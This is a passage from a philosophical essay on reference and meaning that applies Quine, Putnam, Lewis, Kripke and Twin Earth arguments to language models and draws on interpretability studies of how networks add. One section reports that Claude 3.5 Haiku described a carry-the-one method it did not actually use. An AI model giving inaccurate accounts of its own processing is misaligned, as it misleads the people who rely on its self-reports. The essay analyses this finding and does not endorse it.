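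A defender of the rabbit-part translation can translate the colour word as "part of a white animal". But people would presumably also apply that word to a brown rabbit's white foot, which is not part of a white animal. The defender then needs one translation of the colour word when it is combined with "gavagai" and another when it is combined with the word for "foot". Evans held that a theory of meaning should explain how people understand combinations they have never heard, and giving the word the same contribution in every combination explains this better than giving it different ones.

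This is a good reason to prefer rabbits to rabbit parts, though it doesn't show that the rabbit-part dictionary conflicts with anything people say. It is a weaker reason to prefer rabbits to rabbit stages, because a brief stage of a white rabbit is also white. It gives no reason to reject a permutation, because each word still makes the same contribution in every combination. "White" applies to whatever the white things are mapped to, "dog" to whatever the dogs are mapped to, and "white dog" to whatever the white dogs are mapped to.

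### Causes, and the word "causes"

A natural requirement is that a name's referent have a suitable causal connection to people's use of the name. This would exclude the permuted interpretation, because Everest had nothing to do with how Rex got his name.

Putnam thought the requirement did not help. In *Realism and Reason* (1977), he argues against the view that a theory could be ideal by every human standard and still be false. If the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, some interpretation makes it true. Bas van Fraassen, in his own *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), illustrates this with a theory that implies that infinitely many things are water and infinitely many are not. If the world contains only finitely many water molecules, and every sample of water is a finite collection of them, the theory is false as long as "water" denotes water. It can be true only if the word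 denotes something else. So Putnam's argument works only if nothing fixes the word's reference to water.

Putnam dismissed the causal answer, saying that it is as puzzling how "causes" can refer to one particular relation as how "cat" can refer to cats. Suppose we add the sentence "Rex is causally connected to the use of 'Rex'" to the small language. The permutation changes the extension of "is causally connected to" along with everything else, so the sentence stays true even though "Rex" refers to a mountain. On this view, a causal theory of reference is just more theory, which the rival interpretations can also make true.

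David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that this confuses two requirements. A causal theorist requires that the referent really be causally connected to the name, as Rex is and Everest is not, and not merely that the sentence about causes come out true on the chosen interpretation. Lewis compared Putnam's move to a debating strategy that cannot lose, because whoever proposes a constraint has to put it into words, and the challenger can always ask what fixes the reference of those words. But a constraint can operate even if nobody can state it in a way that satisfies a sceptic, just as people digested food before they had a theory of digestion.

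Lewis's distinction seems right, and it answers Putnam's objection to the causal requirement. But it doesn't show that behaviour fixes reference, because a record of what speakers would say doesn't include the history of how a dog got its name. The causal requirement also can't help fix what "seven" refers to if numbers have no causes or effects. And the light that prompts a speaker to say "Gavagai" comes from part of the rabbit's surface during a few seconds of its life, so parts and stages are at least as well causally connected to the word as whole rabbits are.

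### Natural properties

Lewis looked for the decisive constraint in the things that words refer to. Most things and classes are arbitrary mixtures, and only a few follow real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis called these few more eligible to be referents. In his view, the best interpretation balances making people's beliefs true against giving their words eligible referents. It may assign a less eligible referent when there is good reason to. Lewis, for example, referred without difficulty to an object consisting of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe.

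In the world of three objects, the constraint doesn't favour either interpretation of "Rex" or "is a dog", because Everest is as respectable an object as Rex, and a class containing only Everest is no worse than a class containing only Rex. The permuted interpretation of "is bigger than" is worse than the ordinary one, because it relates the Moon to the smaller Everest but also relates Rex to the much larger Moon. In a world with millions of dogs, the permuted extension of "is a dog" would normally be a jumble as well. The constraint therefore favours the ordinary interpretation for the better extensions it gives the predicates.

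Lewis took physics to discover the most eligible properties, such as mass and charge. Cats and pencils are less eligible, because defining them from these properties takes long chains of definitions. It is hard to say how long these chains are, or how much a less eligible referent should count against an interpretation that makes more beliefs true. Lewis accepted that this would leave some indeterminacy. In a footnote he conceded that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. So his constraint rules out interpretations that put cherries in the extension of "cat", but it may barely help with Quine's original example.

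Lewis believed in some such constraint because he found Putnam's conclusion incredible. That is a respectable reason to think that something fixes reference, but it gives weaker support to the claim that natural properties do, since a causal theorist could use the same reasoning.

### Knowing what one means

Unlike those who find the conclusion incredible, Davidson accepted that reference is inscrutable. He thought this was harmless because a theory of meaning only needs to get whole sentences right.

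In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), John Searle thought that Quine had refuted his own assumption that there is no more to meaning than behaviour. Searle knew that he meant rabbits by "rabbit" and not rabbit parts, so if behaviour could not show the difference, the assumption was false. He added that readers can follow Quine's example only because they already understand the difference between the two meanings.

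Quine answered that we take the words of our own language at face value, so "'rabbit' refers to rabbits" is trivially correct. The sentence "by 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" remains true on a permuted interpretation, because the permutation changes both uses of the word in the same way. Searle therefore cannot prove his point by saying it. He could reply that he relies on knowing what he means, not on a sentence that reports it. Even if he does know, a linguist who questions him receives only the sentence, and so does a researcher who asks a language model what it means by a word.

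Williams argues against inscrutability without appealing to private knowledge. On one permuted interpretation, "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal, and on another it refers to the Great Wall of China. A third interpretation applies the first to everything people say before noon and the second to everything they say afterwards. It gives each sentence the right truth conditions at every moment, so verdicts on sentences cannot rule it out, even though names change their reference at noon on this interpretation.

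Suppose someone reasons, "Annie is female; Jen is female; so Annie and Jen are female", and reaches the conclusion just after noon. Williams argues that the reasoning is in good logical order only if the words keep their reference from the premises to the conclusion. If there is no fact about whether they do, there is no fact about whether anyone has ever reasoned well in this way. That is much harder to accept than an odd-sounding claim about London. The argument doesn't show what fixes reference, and it doesn't clearly apply to moderate inscrutability. Whatever rules out the Taj Mahal might also rule out a word that switches from rabbits to rabbit parts at noon, but leave open which of the two the word refers to all day.

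### Matching two vector spaces

Language models may offer another way to fix reference. A model represents a word by a vector, a long list of numbers treated as a point in a space, and words with similar uses tend to lie close together. In *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023), Søgaard argued that such spaces often have nearly the same shape as spaces learned from other languages or from images. If the shapes are similar enough, a program can align the spaces with few or no paired examples. He concluded that a model could learn what words mean from text alone.

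A toy case shows how terms can be matched without pairs. Suppose an English model places "dog" and "wolf" at distance 1, "wolf" and "stone" at distance 3, and "dog" and "stone" at distance 3.5. A French model has three unlabelled points, where x and y are 3 apart, y and z are 1 apart, and x and z are 3.5 apart. The two close points, y and z, must correspond to "dog" and "wolf", so x corresponds to "stone". The point at distance 3 from x is y, so y corresponds to "wolf" and z to "dog". The match is unique because the three distances differ. If "dog" and "wolf" were equally far from "stone", the distances would not distinguish them.

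Real spaces have hundreds of dimensions and agree only roughly, but matching can still succeed. Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), trained a program to translate between different models' vectors for texts, without showing it any text encoded by both models. For the best pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. In some tests the program matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors without a mistake. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, in *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), matched small sets of image categories to words by comparing only the distances within each space.

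These results show that different systems organise their material in strikingly similar ways. But the program connects one set of representations with another, and reference connects representations with things. Suppose the program correctly pairs "dog" with "chien". If we apply one permutation to the referents of all the English and French words, "dog" and "chien" still refer to the same things, but those things are no longer dogs. None of the distances have changed, so the program would produce the same pairs. Similarly, two people could lay one unlabelled star chart over another and get a perfect fit without knowing which stars either chart shows.

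Matching words with the world directly, on the grounds that dogs really are more like wolves than like stones, faces a difficulty that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. Lewis credits Newman's criticism, which was aimed at Bertrand Russell, with anticipating Putnam's argument. Any collection with enough members has relations of any pattern one likes. Assign "dog" to stones, "wolf" to dogs and "stone" to wolves, and define a new relation of "closeness" that holds between stones and dogs. The words then fit the world as well as before. Excluding this assignment requires that closeness among words correspond to real similarity among things, which is Lewis's constraint again. Adding this requirement strengthens Søgaard's argument, but it is a claim about which relations are natural, which the shape of the vector space does not establish.

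A match with a vision model adds a causal link to objects in the world. A vision model's vectors depend on photographs, which depend on what was in front of the camera. If a program pairs "rabbit" with the region of the vision model's space that photographs of rabbits occupy, there is a causal path from rabbits to the match. That is a reason to think the word refers to rabbits rather than mountains or cherries, but it is little reason to prefer rabbits to undetached rabbit parts, because every photograph of a rabbit is also a photograph of those parts.

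## Plus or quus: what a model means by the addition sign

Unlike rabbits, numbers can't be photographed, so the main evidence for what someone means by "plus" is the answers they give to sums. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presented an argument that neither these answers nor any other facts about a speaker settle what the speaker means by "plus". He drew the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and described it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*).

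### 68 + 57

Suppose that Nora has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "+" she has always meant a function that Kripke called quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Quus agrees with addition on all 3,249 sums in which both numbers are below 57 (57 × 57, counting from zero). Even if Nora had done every one correctly, her record would fit both functions and infinitely many others, such as one that gives 6 where quus gives 5.

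The permuted interpretations of "Rex" and "Everest" agreed on every sentence, but quus and addition differ on "68 + 57 = 125", so Nora's answer seems to decide between them. The sceptic replies that she mistakenly departed from what she had always meant. He accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125 and doesn't doubt her memory, but he asks what makes it true that she meant addition.

Kripke allowed more evidence than Quine did, since he let Nora cite any fact, including facts about her mind. She might say that she learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it, unless someone made it by combining two heaps of which at least one had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Any rule she uses to explain "plus" contains words that he can reinterpret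 in the same way. Addition is simpler than quus, and in Lewis's terms more natural, but Kripke thought that simplicity could only help to choose between hypotheses about a fact, and the sceptic denies that there is any fact about what Nora meant.

### What Nora is disposed to say

Carnap would have answered that Nora was disposed to say 125 before anyone asked her. On this view, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum, so Nora's disposition rules out quus. Kripke raised three objections to this answer.

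One problem is that Nora's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. Kripke therefore defined skaddition, which gives the sum if both numbers are small enough that she has some disposition to add them, and 5 otherwise. Everything she is disposed to say fits both addition and skaddition. It doesn't help to ask what she would say with a bigger brain and a longer life, because nobody knows what such changes would do to her, and she might go mad. If we stipulate that she would also carry out her intentions about "+", we assume the fact the sceptic asked for.

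He also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose a man regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would like to say he means addition but gets these sums wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function for which these answers are right. Chisholm's fox raised the same problem for Carnap's definition of "Hund".

Kripke thought nearly all the objections came down to his third, that a disposition is only a fact about what Nora will say. If she meant addition, she *ought* to say 125, whether or not she does.

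Defenders of dispositions have a good reply to the first objection. Simon Blackburn pointed out in 1984 that a fragile glass could break in infinitely many ways, though it will break at most once, so a finite thing can have unlimited dispositions. Jared Warren argued in 2018 that Kripke had attacked too simple a version of the view. A better version starts from the steps of a calculation. If Nora adds in columns, each column gives her two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. She writes a digit, carries if necessary and moves one column to the left. Repeating these steps would give her the sum of two numbers of any length. She will not live to finish the longest sums, but how she treats a column does not depend on how many she has already done. To follow skaddition she would have to keep track of the length and change what she does at some point, and she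 has no disposition to do that.

The steps also help us identify mistakes. If the man who answers 10 to 6 + 5 would take it back after counting on his fingers, his disposition to correct himself gives us a reason to call the answer a mistake. If every check he knew led him to 10, it would be much less clear that he meant addition.

They do less to answer the third objection, because a disposition to correct oneself is still only a disposition. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reports that Kripke made this point about machines in a 1984 lecture. Every real calculator eventually breaks down, so we say that it multiplies because it would give the product if it did not malfunction. But a device malfunctions only relative to a program it is supposed to run. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero above it.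 An output of zero above the limit is a malfunction in a multiplier but correct in a nultiplier. The makers' intentions settle which of the two a calculator is, but a device that fell from the sky would have no makers. A worn gear does differ physically from a part that checks for large numbers, as a defender of dispositions could point out, but calling the worn gear a defect still means comparing the machine with a program.

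A trained network falls somewhere between the calculator and the device from the sky. Its makers intended it to give right answers, but nobody wrote the procedure it uses to find them.

### Correction by other people

Kripke's own solution, which he also attributed to Wittgenstein, concedes that no fact about Nora makes it true that she means addition. Other people may still say that she does if her use of "+" agrees with theirs in enough cases. The people around her thus provide the standard that was missing from her dispositions. If a customer insists that 68 + 57 = 5, the shopkeeper will correct him, and if he goes on like this, people will stop saying that he means addition.

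However, a community has also added only finitely many numbers, so its whole record fits some version of skaddition. This doesn't refute Kripke's solution, because he never claimed to find a fact that would exclude skaddition. But it does mean that his solution doesn't explain what makes "+" stand for addition.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies the community view to machines. It argues that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate and correct one's performance. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue that a benchmark, as a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases, does not hold a model to a rule the way an ongoing practice holds a speaker. They are right about benchmarks, but people also correct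 language models during training and in conversation. And if the community requires only agreement in enough cases, a model that adds well should pass. To exclude it, one must also require speakers to take part in correcting others, or to care about being corrected.

### Sums longer than any in training

Barman and colleagues trained several small language models on addition and then tested them on longer numbers. Llama-3.2-1B, which was trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94.4% of sums in that range right. It got 0.1% right with numbers of 16 or 17 digits, and none with 18 or 19. If the model's dispositions determine what "+" means for it, then "+" means a function that mostly matches addition up to 15 digits and almost never matches it beyond that.

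One could also say that the model means addition and fails at long sums. Barman and colleagues conclude that such models have not acquired the rule, but they acknowledge that longer sums test both reading longer numerals and adding them. Another of their results suggests that reading was part of the problem. They trained another model, Qwen3-0.6B, on numbers of up to 20 digits, and it got no sums right with 23 or 24 digits. When they added information about each digit's column, but no instructions for carrying, it got 34.2% right.

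Correct answers do not show which rule a model used, either. The researchers gave the larger Qwen3-32B an explicit procedure for adding one column at a time and asked it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of these.

### Clocks and pizzas

The networks whose arithmetic researchers have studied most closely do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used a clock with 59 hours, numbered 0 to 58, on which 40 + 30 is 11. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so a researcher can test them all. That leaves no untested inputs on which the network's answers could differ from addition, as quus does, though one could still ask what the network's addition sign would mean for 68, a number it can't receive.

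Zhong and colleagues found what they took to be two algorithms. Both start by placing the numbers around a circle. An ordinary clock face is enough to show the difference:

- The Clock algorithm adds angles. Ten o'clock is at 300° and three o'clock at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock.
- The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. For every pair with the same sum, this point lies on the same line through the centre, so the network can read off the sum from the line.

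The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face, because the point halfway between them is the centre, which is on every line. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are close. The network made up for this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When the researchers left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of the questions right, and with three it got 91.4%.

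The two kinds of network gave the same answers but scored them differently. A network scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. In the Pizza network, the score of the right answer depended on how far apart the two numbers were, while in the Clock network it did not. A behavioural test that recorded scores as well as answers could therefore distinguish the networks.

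Later work has cast doubt on the difference. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both kinds of network carry out a single abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says that a few remainders are sometimes enough to identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Because 59 is prime, it cannot be split into smaller factors as 91 can, so the networks use groups of nearby numbers instead. McCracken and colleagues allow that the detailed circuits may differ, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures.

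In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined two that the 2023 researchers had published. They found that the supposed Clock network had the same disc-shaped arrangement as the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in networks of this kind. So researchers who could inspect every weight of very small networks still disagreed about whether two of them used the same procedure, partly because the answer depends on how much detail counts as part of the procedure.

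### Six months after August

Larger models reuse their arithmetic on questions that aren't ordinary sums. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It represents the months in a circle but doesn't find the answer by moving around it. The same 28 neurons do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

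Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, explains how the model adds in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The model represents a number by its remainders after division by several other numbers, and adds each kind of remainder separately. For 6 + 8, the remainders are 0 after division by 2, 4 after division by 5, and 4 after division by 10. Numbers such as 4, 14 and 24 all fit these remainders, and larger divisors such as 100 narrow the answer to 14. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm.

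The month questions also help with Kripke's objection about mistakes. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the same Llama model answers every month question correctly if the sum is 12 or less, but only 36.3% of questions when sums go up to 96. When Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model often gave the number it had reached before choosing a month. For questions it had got wrong, such as twenty months after October (a sum of 30), it had the right number in 63% of trials. In those trials it had added correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month. This is a good reason to say that the model made a mistake in a late step, rather than that it uses a strange kind of addition that changes after 12, as its answers alone might suggest. The standard that makes this a mistake still comes from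 the people who ask about months.

### How Claude said it added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two pathways working in parallel. One estimated the total at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the total ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, its reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, but they had found no such procedure. They suggested that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a separate process.

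The researchers had good evidence for the last-digit pathway because interfering with it changed the model's prediction. The same internal unit was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959, so the correct year was 1995. When they replaced the unit with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

Claude's explanation was therefore false as a report of what it had done, but it might still be evidence of what Claude means by "+". A person who sees at a glance that 36 + 59 is 95 may defend the answer by adding column by column, and we would take that method to show what she counts as a correct sum. If Claude used the same method to check its answers, and gave up those that failed, the method could also show what Claude counts as a correct sum. A single explanation does not show that Claude uses the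 method this way, and it does not answer Kripke's sceptic, who would ask what Claude means by "carry".

### A function or an algorithm

On the simplest view, "+" means addition, however anyone computes it. A clerk who adds on paper understands a colleague who says "36 + 59 = 95", without knowing that the colleague used an abacus. A child who stops counting on her fingers and learns to add in columns has not changed what she means by "plus". On this view, the Clock and Pizza networks mean the same thing by their addition sign, if they mean anything by it, whoever is right about their algorithms.

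The logician Yiannis Moschovakis, in *A Logical Calculus of Meaning and Synonymy*, proposes that the meaning of an expression is an algorithm that computes what the expression stands for. He was dissatisfied with Carnap's intensions because they make "there are infinitely many odd numbers" synonymous with "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both are true in every possible case, but the algorithms for finding their truth values differ. For "John loves Mary's sister", the algorithm finds John and Mary, then Mary's sister, and checks whether John loves her.

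Moschovakis's proposal does not imply that the Clock and Pizza networks mean different things by "+". His algorithms are abstract, and he does not require that anyone be able to run them. His formal language assigns values directly to its basic words. If "+" is one of these, the algorithm for "36 + 59" applies addition in a single step and does not specify how a clerk or a network carries out that step. The proposal does distinguish x + 1 from (x + 2) − 1, because they combine different operations.

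The networks differ in what they mean by "+" only if its meaning is the procedure that a system actually runs. On that view, Claude's explanation would misdescribe what it means by "+", and the child would change what she means by it when she learned to add in columns. We would also have to decide how much detail belongs to a procedure, which the researchers who studied the networks disagree about. The view that "+" means its function avoids these problems, and seems better for a single sign.

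Differences in procedure can still reveal differences in function. Two networks might give the same answers to all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers below 57, though only one of them first checks whether either number is 57 or more. Someone who found the check could predict that the networks would give different answers to 68 + 57 before testing either of them on it.

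## Water on Twin Earth: do a language model's words refer?

Two robots built from the same blueprint can use the name "Rex" for two different dogs. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam argued that the same can happen with an ordinary word like "water". If he was right, two speakers can refer to different things even if they would always give the same responses. The argument bears on language models, many of which have learned about water only from text.

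### Two liquids and one word

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks, tastes and feels exactly like Earth. The liquid in its rivers quenches thirst and falls as rain, and the people there call it "water", but it is a compound Putnam called XYZ, not H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew this chemistry. Suppose a woman named Ada lived on Earth then and had an exact counterpart on Twin Earth. Each of them would call a glass of either liquid "water".

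Putnam held that Ada's word still applied only to H₂O, and her counterpart's only to XYZ. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) says that we can truly say there is no water on Twin Earth, and that its inhabitants can truly say in their own language that there is none on Earth. Mandelkern and Linzen deny that "water" changed its meaning when chemists found the formula, because the chemists discovered what water was. Carnap might have disagreed, since he thought chemists had chosen to define sulphuric acid by its formula. On his view, XYZ might have fallen in the zone of vagueness of Ada's word.

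Suppose that Putnam is right, and that Carnap's linguist questions Ada about possible cases. He asks her to imagine that the liquid in her rivers is H₂O and that a traveller brings back some XYZ, then asks whether the traveller's sample would be water. She says no, and so does her counterpart. If he reverses the two formulas, both say the H₂O would not be water. Each is disposed to apply "water" to whatever is the same stuff as the liquid around her. The linguist can discover that rule by asking, but which liquid it picks out depends on what is actually in her rivers.

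Ada and her counterpart cannot be exact duplicates, because human bodies are mostly water, but two language models can be. If an engineer on each planet trains a model on the same strings of text, all written before 1750, with the same starting weights and the same procedure, the finished models will have identical weights and give the same answer to every question. If their words refer at all, "water" refers to H₂O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's, and nobody could discover this difference by questioning the models or reading their weights.

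The Twin Earth case differs from the permutation argument, which involves many rival interpretations of a single language. Here each interpretation is correct on one of the planets, and a chemist could tell which by testing a sample from the river.

### Luke and Peano

Names are a clearer case because they do not involve chemists' definitions. In lectures from 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke argued against the view, once held by many philosophers, that a name refers to whoever fits what speakers believe about its bearer. Most people who have heard of Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that Gödel had stolen the proof from an unknown man named Schmidt. People who credit Gödel with the proof would then be saying something false about Gödel, rather than talking about Schmidt.

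In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, a student named Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof. Luke texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's belief, it would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But the message is false, so Luke refers to Peano despite knowing almost nothing about him. He may even be wrong that people called the man "Peano" in his lifetime.

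Kripke explained this by a chain of use. Someone names a thing, other people pick up the name from them, and later speakers pick it up in turn. Luke got "Peano" from a writer who got it from others, and the chain leads back to Peano, not Gödel. Real chains are often messier. Putnam added that speakers rely on experts. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech, but points at an elm and says "This is a beech", has said something false. His word "beech" applies to beeches because botanists and others in his community can tell the trees apart.

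A linguist who knew only Luke's dispositions would probably write "the man who proved incompleteness" next to "Peano" in the dictionary. To correct the entry, the linguist would have to find out where Luke got the name.

### An octopus on the telegraph cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that language models lack such connections to the world, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages along an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts sending replies itself.

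The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander says she has built a coconut catapult, it can send the kind of congratulations she is used to getting. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus fails here because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" stands for.

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks or sounds. Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that they take meaning to be a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Bender and Koller conclude that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

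The story's prediction about behaviour does not hold for present-day chatbots, which can give advice about bears and sticks because their training text, unlike the islanders' messages, covers both. But the claim about meaning does not depend on the octopus giving bad advice. An octopus that had intercepted a thousand camping manuals might save the islander's life without ever having connected the word "bear" with bears. A reply to Bender and Koller must explain what that connection is.

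### From the octopus to the speech community

Mandelkern and Linzen answer a narrower argument than Bender and Koller's. They ask whether a model's words refer, not whether the model has learned what those words refer to. Their reply has four steps.

1. The history of the word "Peano" in Luke's community connects his use of it to Peano.
2. Luke does not have to perceive Peano, recognise him or hold true beliefs about him.
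3. A model's training text has a history of the same kind, because the people who wrote it were using "Peano" for Peano. The text has this history even if the model cannot trace it.
4. If the model belongs to a community that uses "Peano" for Peano, its word refers to Peano too.

The argument depends almost entirely on the condition in its last step, that chatbots belong to the community. Ants that happen to trace a sentence about Peano in the sand do not belong to it. Mandelkern and Linzen think chatbots look much more like Luke than like the ants, but they do not claim to have shown that chatbots are members.

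One reason to doubt that a model's words refer is that reference may require certain intentions. Luke's case rules out a requirement that speakers intend a word to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, since that intention would make his word refer to Gödel. A more plausible requirement is that they intend to use the word for whatever their community uses it for. This intention need not be explicit, since small children use names successfully without any idea of a speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have such an implicit intention.

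They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say his words refer to things outside the chamber, which is a good reason to think that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. But Izzy is human, and readers will assume he has ordinary human intentions, so his case does not help show whether a model's words refer.

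### Marion Starlight

A model's words might refer even if the model belongs to no speech community. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe a page of a Shakespeare biography blowing into a copier that is running by accident. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They call this derivative reference because it depends on what the original author wrote.

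A program can also produce new sentences that derive their meaning from old ones. For example, it might take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replace the name with another from its data. The result, "Barack Obama was born in 1564", is false but meaningful, although perhaps nobody had written it before. A program that copies words at random might produce the same string, but only by accident, and Lederman and Mahowald do not count that string as meaningful. They think that a language model's sentences, unlike the random program's, do derive their meaning from earlier text. Models reliably produce intelligible text when trained on it, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

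Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had called Robespierre "Marion Starlight" before, so the model could not have copied the name and its reference from earlier uses. In a purer version of the task, a model would draw a new picture from keyboard characters and name its parts, so the things named would also be new. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this but did not test it.

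They looked for human intentions that might supply the missing reference:

- People rate a model's answers during training, but models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful.
- Developers may intend a model's words to have their usual meanings, but the same model could have been built only to measure how probable sentences are.
- The user may intend the new name to refer to someone, but a random process could have generated the same prompt.
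- Readers may give the name its meaning, but they can also read a meaning into marks that the wind makes in sand.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest it may be simpler to say the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who finds interpretationism at all likely should therefore treat the invented name as some evidence that models have intentions, though someone who rejects the view has less reason to do so.

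The reference of "Marion Starlight" can also be explained without intentions. Kripke allowed that a description can fix the reference of a new name, as when the police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders. The phrases that describe Marion Starlight, such as "the French monarchy", already had histories of use, so the new name could get its reference from them. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) similarly argue that if a friend had written the same text while thinking of the politician Paul Barras and had muddled the facts, the text would still be about Robespierre.

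But most of the description also fits Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. A researcher could restart the conversation from the same point many times and ask each time where Marion Starlight was born. If the model always answered "Arras", Robespierre's birthplace, this would support the claim that the name already stood for him. If it sometimes gave Saint-Just's birthplace, the model would seem to be settling whom the name stood for only when asked, as Karl may have done with the creature that was part hawk.

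### Consumers of names

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) thinks that philosophers have been applying the wrong kind of theory to language models. Many ask whether a model's internal states meet the conditions for thoughts about the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, for example, require that such a state carry information about a thing and have been selected for doing so. They suggest that a model could meet the second condition when human raters reward true answers. Grindrod finds it odd that this comparatively small addition to training should determine whether a model's words have meaning. He instead uses theories of how words have meaning.

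One comes from Gareth Evans, who held that a community associates a body of information with each name. Some people, the producers, deal with the bearer directly and can add to this information or correct it. Others, the consumers, only draw on it, but they refer to the bearer all the same. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod proposes that language models are consumers of every name they use. This concedes something to Bender and Koller, since the connection between word and thing depends on people who do what the octopus cannot. (The description fits text-only models best. A system that examines new photographs of a comet has some of the contact with the world that Evans expected of producers.)

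Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using a name. He needed this condition mainly to settle which bearer a speaker means when several share a name. Grindrod drops the condition and suggests that later parts of a conversation might settle this instead. A critic can fairly reply that Grindrod has removed the condition that models were most likely to fail.

Ruth Millikan's theory requires no such removal. She compares words to devices that people keep reproducing because they benefit both speakers and hearers. A new use of a word is meaningful if the word's function helps explain why the word was reproduced. The function of "Peano" does not explain the ants' trail. Grindrod argues that a word's function does help explain its appearance in a model's output, because people's purposes in using words shaped the patterns that the model learned. A program that chooses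 each word based only on the previous one captures too little of those patterns for the same argument to apply. On this account, the same printed sentence could be meaningful or meaningless depending on what produced it.

### Bats, boots and slips of the tongue

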